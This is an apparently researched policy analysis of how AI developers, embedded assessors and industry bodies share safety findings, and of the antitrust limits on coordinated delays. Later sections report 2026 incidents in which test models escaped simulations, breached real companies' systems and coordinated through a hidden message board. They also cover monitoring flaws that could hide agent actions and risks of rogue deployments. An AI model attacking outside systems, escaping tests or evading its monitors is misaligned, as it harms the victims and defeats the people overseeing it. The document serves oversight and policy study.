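Anthropic agreed to looser terms on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed from a report and whether METR agrees with the removal. Outsiders then at least know that the withheld material exists, which Dye's silent firms never have to reveal. Anthropic compared the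 arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. METR is the only assessor in the top one of Anthropic's three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval, while those in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give its four assessors narrower tasks. thezvi quotes the announcements at length. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information before the assessors publish.

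| Assessor and host | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, minus customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour, for four months | Two reports, minus confidential information |
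| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, minus confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the main training, for six weeks | Findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

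OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

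According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. An assessor in this position still depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses.

### The first reports

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found flaws in the company's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently say if it had done so. OpenAI told them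 it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. A rival that read the summary would have learned that such a system can fail, but not enough to check its own system for the same flaw.

On 5 November, METR published a report on the speed of AI development at Anthropic, not on misalignment. The work had begun before the embedded programme, under weaker terms. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto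 freno a la IA* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable for findings about speed, because competitors could copy the methods. It applies less well to misalignment findings, which competitors need to understand to look for the same fault, though many findings contain both kinds of information.

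### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn a great deal from employees, so it matters how developers treat employees who talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on monitoring, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said a manager told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

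Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email inbox. She said she had previously needed access to it for work and had been unable to get IT staff to remove that access. OpenAI denied that any of this concerned safety advocacy. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment, and neither side has published evidence that settles the matter.

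Whichever account is right, the researchers still at OpenAI know that a colleague who worked closely with an assessor lost his job, but they don't know exactly what he did wrong. They may reasonably say less to the next assessor. The dismissals also affected contact between rivals, since Balesni had been doing cross-company work on keeping AI systems monitorable, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

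### Can a confidential assessor inform rivals?

An assessor that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI may know things about each that the other would like to know, but it has promised not to pass them on. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive even from colleagues inside METR.

METR tried one way around this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and published a single report on all four. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small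 rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments hard to shut down.

METR sent all four companies a draft of its public report a week before publication, and the finished report names them all, so each could tell that the others had seen the same conclusion. It was therefore close to common knowledge among them that an assessor with inside access considered the danger real across the industry. But no company could tell from this whether the other three agreed.

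The report also left out much of what the companies would have wanted to know about one another. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusion. An assessor could go further without naming anyone. Suppose METR announced that at least one of the four companies had a model that could evade its monitors. A company that had checked its own model and found nothing would then know that at least one of the other three had the fault. If there were only two companies, it would know its rival had the fault, so anonymity gives little protection in such a small industry. A company that had found the fault in its own model would learn nothing about the others.

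Any participant could also have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing company, such as xAI, was never invited, declined, or withdrew after seeing its private report. If METR published the list of participants at the start of an assessment, rivals could see any later withdrawal and draw their own conclusions.

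## How are unpublished findings shared, and does competition law allow it?

Assessors bound by confidentiality can tell rivals very little, so a developer that wants to warn its competitors privately has to do so itself, either directly or through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The Forum's agreement

In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders asked it to build secure ways to share information about AI risks. Its staff later spent about a year working out with members' lawyers and technical experts what competitors could tell one another. All the members signed the resulting voluntary agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025). The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

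Members may share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images crafted to make a model fail) and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members may share who the attackers might be, how they work and what traces they leave.
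- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Forum has described only in outline how information passes between companies. While preparing the agreement, it tested briefings on members' published work. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum notified researchers in similar roles at other members. Under the agreement, members can confidentially offer information in any of the three categories through legal and technical systems that the Forum built. The Forum aims to connect the teams at each company that work directly on the risk. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, safety research, planning for incidents and writing internal safety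 policies.

Delaying a model is not among the nine listed purposes. A member that received an alarming item could perhaps tighten its own release rules, since those are internal safety policies, but none of the purposes covers members deciding together to hold models back.

The Forum hasn't said publicly whether every item goes to all six members, or whether recipients can see who else received it. It can act as a mediator only if it sends each item to everyone. If members mostly exchange items in pairs, they may end up like Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, who all released even though each was willing to hold back. The full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out.

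### Does a misalignment finding qualify?

The Forum's descriptions of the three categories don't mention misalignment or deception. Suppose Alder discovers that its newest model blackmails people in tests. The finding is arguably a vulnerability, since the flaw compromises the model's intended functionality. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve people attacking a model, and nobody attacked this one. Model autonomy, listed under capabilities, comes closer, but it concerns what a model can do, and the blackmail test is a propensity evaluation. Alder could more easily share evidence that its model can escape its controls than evidence that it tends to lie.

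A willing member could probably fit most serious misalignment findings into one of the categories. The Forum names loss of control among the risks that call for better information channels, and safety research is a permitted use. But the member's lawyers would have a reason to hesitate, because the agreement's narrow scope is part of what is meant to keep it within competition law. Members are not obliged to share, so they can withhold a finding if they are unsure it qualifies.

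The same online comment suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share sensitive safety work confidentially with other developers even when they would not let them publish it, because a private warning causes less embarrassment.

### What members have actually shared

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. In May it reported that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not said how many items were exchanged or given an example of one that changed a decision to train or release a model. These are the Forum's own accounts of its success,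 and nothing in them indicates that a member has shared a misalignment finding through the channel.

The best-reported use of the Forum served its members' commercial interests as well as safety. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Hindustan Times in April 2026, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation of their models by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed its part. American officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person familiar with the findings. Distillation is also a safety concern because distilled models often lack the safeguards of the originals.

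Even so, the sharing remained limited, because the companies weren't sure what competition law allowed. That is a discouraging sign for misalignment findings, which companies have less reason to share. Reporting a distillation attempt exposes somebody else's conduct and helps every member if the copying stops, but a company that reports its own model's deception exposes itself, and its competitors get most of the benefit.

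### Developers outside the Forum

Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum, which he directs, still had six members. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them. The Forum had said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but did not name any. Its members more often warn about Chinese developers than treat them as possible recipients of warnings. In February, for example, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through distillation.

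A warning sent through the Forum could therefore persuade six companies without reaching at least four serious competitors. Any member deciding whether to hold back would have to consider that some rivals may never have seen the evidence.

xAI does take part in another arrangement through its owner, SpaceX, which signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026 to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor of model safety and announce a process for monitoring whether its models stay out of systems they should not enter. Because the dates are public, each signatory knows what the others have promised and when to expect it. The announced milestones concern controls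 inside each company, and none requires a company to tell the others what its auditor finds.

### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were already discussing it before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

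*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out what companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. Members of the working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. Some thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, had too few resources to do the job alone.

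The reported plans don't settle who would receive the incident reports, which matters for joint restraint. If members had to report to the authority and it passed each report to all of them, a developer would learn of a rival's incident without relying on the rival's goodwill, and would know that the others had been told. If the reports stayed with the authority's staff, the arrangement would resemble reporting to a government.

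FINRA also has a federal supervisor, which the new authority would lack. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. American courts have sometimes protected self-regulation in finance from antitrust law because the Commission supervises it, as the Supreme Court did in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), a case about fixed commissions. The three AI companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find consensus in the industry first, and the partnership stalled. Without federal oversight, their authority would probably have to defend its rules under ordinary competition law.

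Under the timetable The Information reported in September, the authority could open within weeks, but agreeing on a rule requiring members to disclose incidents to one another would take longer.

### Duties to report to governments

Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents, though mostly for their own use.

| Jurisdiction | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
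| European Union | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. The code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

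None of these duties requires a developer to inform its competitors. California's emergency office will publish annual summaries, but it will anonymise and combine the reports, so a rival may learn that something happened without learning enough to test its own models for it. Reportable incidents in the state include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most findings from propensity evaluations would not be reportable.

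A federal law might collect the reports in one place. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that month that would make the largest developers report critical incidents to federal regulators. Breaking the bill's rules would bring fines of up to $1 million a day. If the law allowed it, regulators who saw the same fault at two companies could warn the others.

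The Frontier Model Forum keeps its exchange separate from mandatory reporting, according to slides it prepared for a government workshop in May 2026. It argues that companies will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The worry is reasonable, but the separation means that a company may give a regulator a full account of an incident while its competitors, who may be training a model with the same fault, hear nothing.

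### Why sharing a finding is safer than agreeing to wait

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts the agreements rivals may make. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, chiefly agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

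Courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive. Test transcripts are far less sensitive than prices. If Alder shows Birch how its model came to blackmail someone, both can build better models and still compete to sell them.

An agreement to hold models back limits what customers can buy, so it needs a much stronger defence, and American courts have been unsympathetic to the most obvious one, that competition is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had barred one another from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. They argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because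 Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they told a court that racing makes models dangerous. They might do better to argue that a short, narrow delay makes the eventual product more trustworthy and so helps the market work.

Two cases involving carmakers show how lawful cooperation on technology can turn into an unlawful agreement. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls. They had shared patents, but had also allegedly agreed to adopt new devices only on a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. They did this by agreeing on the size of the tanks that held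 the cleaning fluid. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, such as a common design for the tank's filler neck.

Unlike the carmakers, who had agreed to make their products dirtier than they could have been, AI developers would be agreeing to make theirs safer, and European law gives that difference some weight. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, but it allows an agreement that brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers that together supplied most of the European market agree to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models.

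An agreement to withhold a model until its developers fix a specific fault looks somewhat like the washing machine case. An indefinite cap on capability would be harder to defend, because it would keep better products off the market and its benefit, an avoided accident, is hard to measure.

Alder can send Birch evidence of the danger fairly safely, but sending evidence of what it plans to do is riskier. Exchanges about plans receive the closest scrutiny under competition law, and they are also the exchanges that joint restraint needs most.

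| What Alder tells Birch | What Birch learns | Likely risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, transcripts and code from a test | That the danger may be real | Low, if Birch uses them for safety |
| Alder's researchers think the result is serious | That Alder is concerned | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Alder won't release its model before June | What Alder intends | High, because this is a competitor's future plan |
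| Alder will wait if Birch does | That Alder is offering a deal | Very high, and higher still if Birch accepts |

The EU's Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that competitors can break competition law by meeting just once to discuss their future conduct, and that courts may presume the companies used what they heard.

Making the offer in public doesn't remove the legal risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which sold newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors how Valassis would raise its prices if its only large rival did not compete for its customers, and the agency treated this as an invitation to collude. A public promise to pause if others pause has a similar form, although a regulator might be more lenient if the promise concerned safety. A developer that reads a competitor's published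 finding and independently decides to wait has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under competition law.

### Guidance, and the lack of it

In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from properly sharing information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually technical, like the signature of malicious software, and very different from prices or business plans. Congress exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law in 2015.

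The Forum's categories of vulnerabilities and threats closely resemble cyber information, so the agencies' reasoning applies well to sharing them. A transcript of a model lying to its users is also technical and reveals little about prices. But it involves no attacker, so a cautious lawyer couldn't rely on the 2014 statement alone.

In December 2024, the same two agencies withdrew their more general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In those guidelines, the agencies had explained how they would weigh joint projects and promised to leave most collaborations alone if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market. The Forum's members probably had too large a share to qualify, so they mainly lost the explanation. In his June testimony, Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export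 control law, especially about distillation.

### The proposed exemption

On 13 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to settle the question in law by submitting an amendment to the annual bill that authorises defence spending. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) covers several AI security risks. One is the potential for an AI system to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including through deceptive or evasive activity. This describes misalignment far more directly than the Forum's categories do.

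The amendment would protect two activities from antitrust law:

1. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing it. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so a cross-evaluation would qualify.
2. Companies could exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay or limit on developing, training or releasing AI. They would first have to notify the Attorney General in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.

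The companies would have to give notice but would not need permission. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. A company sued by a competitor or customer would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. The companies could not use an exchange about safety to fix prices or divide up a market.

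Read literally, the wording protects the exchange of information to coordinate a delay but not the agreement to delay, and a court might have to decide whether the agreement is covered. The senators presumably meant to cover both, since the notice must describe the "proposed coordinated delay", but a company's lawyers would want this made explicit. The government would also have to keep each notice from the public, so a developer outside the arrangement would not learn from it that others were delaying and would have no new reason to join them. The European Commission could still apply its own law.

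The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which here means that senators had filed it but not voted on it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. If so, the exemption was provisional, because the Senate had not begun debating its bill. A vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, and the House passed its own version 219 to 206 eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

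The Senate appears not to have passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate armed services committee's. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), members of Congress were still pressing at the end of November for additions to the year-end bill, such as tighter controls on chip exports. The exemption has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again, under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

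### Do the companies need an exemption?

OpenAI's position is that its current talks with Anthropic and Google need no antitrust waiver. This is plausible for discussions of test methods, incident reports and auditor qualifications. Competitors in many industries write safety standards together, and American courts usually judge those standards by the rule of reason.

Others in the industry have asked Congress and federal regulators for more protection, in the form of a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). "Moat-digging" refers to the usual objection that leading companies would use safety as an excuse to keep smaller rivals from catching up, which a broad exemption would make easy. The Schiff–Banks version partly guards against this because companies would have to name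 a particular risk and could lose their protection in court.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different activities. Companies probably don't need a waiver to discuss how to test models, but the common capability limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would be an agreement between competitors to restrict what they develop. Private plaintiffs can sue over such an agreement and collect three times their losses, so a friendly administration could not guarantee the companies protection from liability.

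Governments can also restrain several developers without any agreement between them. Lau and colleagues describe how, in June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a family of models to approved partners. A company that obeys a government order has not conspired with its competitors. Informal encouragement offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions.

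## How did word of the 2026 incidents reach the other developers?

By the end of July 2026, four frontier developers knew that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI learned from the victim that its agents were responsible. Anthropic searched its records after reading OpenAI's announcement, and Meta and Google heard from a testing contractor they both used. The Frontier Model Forum may also have passed on warnings, but neither Anthropic's account nor the contractor's mentions it.

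The contractor, Irregular, is a start-up in Tel Aviv that tests models' hacking abilities before release. It builds a simulated network for a fictional company, asks a model to break in and records how far it gets. Developers lower some safeguards for these tests to see the most a model can do. Irregular mistakenly left some simulations connected to the internet, and in a small fraction of runs a model attacked a real company.

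### Who knew, and when

In the first table, a developer "knew" once it had recognised its own model's part in an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives exact dates for the company's own case. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the Hugging Face case from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Public accounts of the other cases give vaguer dates. For example, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, but dates this only to June.

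| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When someone outside knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 13–16 July (Hugging Face) | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | June | Unclear | Unclear | September |
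| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (Irregular and the victims) | 30 July |
| Meta's model breached a company | Unclear | By late July | By late July (Irregular) | 5 August |
| Google's model got into three companies' systems | May | By late July | By late July (Irregular) | 18 September |

The second table gives the delays in days, with a range where only the month of an incident is public. The figures for Meta and Google are also based on the assumption that Irregular alerted them between 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular about the problem, and 31 July.

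| Case | Days until the developer knew | Further days until the public knew whose model it was | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7–9 | 1 | The victim |
| Australian websites | Unclear | Unclear (63–121 in all) | Apparently the developer |
| Anthropic | 85–114 for the earliest breach | 6 | The developer |
| Meta | Unclear | 5–9 | The press |
| Google | 57–91 | 49–53 | The press |

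Anthropic noticed its earliest breach after about three months and published it six days later. The two victims it had reached by then had not detected anything either. Google heard about its case at about the same time as Meta but made no public statement for another seven weeks.

The length of OpenAI's delay depends on when the company is considered to have known. Staff had noticed the agents' message board in late May, about eight weeks before the company's announcement. According to Willison, the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then deleted their messages and reported a software flaw to the supplier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs. If OpenAI had understood these signs and shared them, rivals could have started checking their own systems before the attack.

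### From Hugging Face to Anthropic

Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July but did not know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. A developer reading this had reason to strengthen its defences against outsiders, but little reason to suspect its own tests.

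OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI traced an attack on its own research systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) wrote the next day that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI realised that the two attacks were one only after Hugging Face replied.

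Anthropic's response is the best evidence that one developer's disclosure can prompt another to look for the same fault. It began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and wrote that the announcement had prompted the review. It stopped all such tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access to real systems in six of them. The search had to be large because someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement, which also gave it a reason to go through the whole record.

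The July review either missed or did not cover a fourth incident. Anthropic reported it later, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

In its post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have said that it searched its records because of a rival's news. They may have searched without saying so, since a developer that found nothing would have little reason to announce it.

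### What Irregular passed on

Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face's post. Irregular later said that it had told all the affected developers in late July. So Irregular served as a link between firms, and it reached Google weeks before the public learned that Google had a case.

Anthropic's search probably set off these warnings, an inference that fits the dates and the order of events. Anthropic wrote that neither company had known of the faulty set-up before its review. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, the contractor Irregular wrote that it had reviewed its logs after working on the issue with one customer, which it did not name. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* traces the warning to Google back to the Hugging Face news. Both accounts could be right, because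 that news started Anthropic's search.

OpenAI published the cases involving its own models on 4 August. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Irregular in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, as in one of Anthropic's cases. OpenAI had also heard from the UK AI Security Institute, which published its own report that day after warning GitHub, the software platform its test agents had misused. This was the only case in which a government body was among the first to speak publicly.

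Meta confirmed its case the next day, after a newspaper found out about it. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the model had made changes inside the other company's systems. Irregular told the BBC that the cause was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). ITPro also reported that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, so a reader could have suspected in early August that Google was affected too.

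Google confirmed its case on Friday 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew. Google told reporters it had seen no need for a public announcement because its model had stopped each time and its safety checks had worked.

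Irregular's report made Google's silence harder to detect. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had made none. Elsewhere in the report it referred, more accurately, to "some of the relevant parties". Anyone who relied on the first phrase would have thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers affected.

Irregular partly acted as a mediator for its customers, like the one in the electronic mail game. But it has not published its warnings, so it is unclear whether each developer learned which others had the same problem. Customers could work some of this out after Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July. Developers that did not use Irregular had to rely on the news.

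### What rivals could learn from the accounts

The evidence about OpenAI's agents came out in stages. The July announcement established that a developer's own models could escape a test and attack another company. Fifteen days later, at Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had cooperated through a hidden message board. On 26 August, OpenAI published 37 pages of detailed evidence and METR and Redwood Research published 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two outside groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so rivals had no independent analysis of the signs in May and June, which would have been the most useful for spotting the same behaviour early.

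Anthropic's first post was more informative about how models behave. Its test instructions had said that there was no internet access, and its three models responded differently as signs emerged that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to thinking that it was in a simulation.
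- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

This gave rivals something specific to test, namely what their own models do when a simulation turns out to be real. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that even the newest model had gone further than it should have before stopping.

Irregular disagreed with this emphasis. It argued that the incident it described revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected website. That argument is about capability, whereas whether a model stops when it recognises a real target depends on its propensities. Anthropic's three models differed in this respect, and Google's model reportedly stopped in all three of its cases. Other developers could have used this comparison seven weeks earlier.

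Security experts found little to learn from Irregular's report. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that outside readers could not falsify anything in it. The report left out the total number of incidents and explained the shared company name in three ways that Woodward thought incompatible. Its one useful figure was that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular's view that companies should agree, before an incident happens, on how to share transcripts is sensible, because by August each customer was deciding alone what to release and when.

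The developers also explained the incidents differently, which could affect what others chose to fix. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration. Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it said Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal and needed further training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. A rival that accepted Meta's explanation might check its test networks but leave its training unchanged.

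### OpenAI's promise to report misalignment

OpenAI's September procedure was meant to replace such case-by-case decisions. If Google had learned of its case on 31 July and followed OpenAI's twelve-day deadline, it would have published by 18 August, a month before it did. But Google could have claimed the exception for complex cases involving other organisations.

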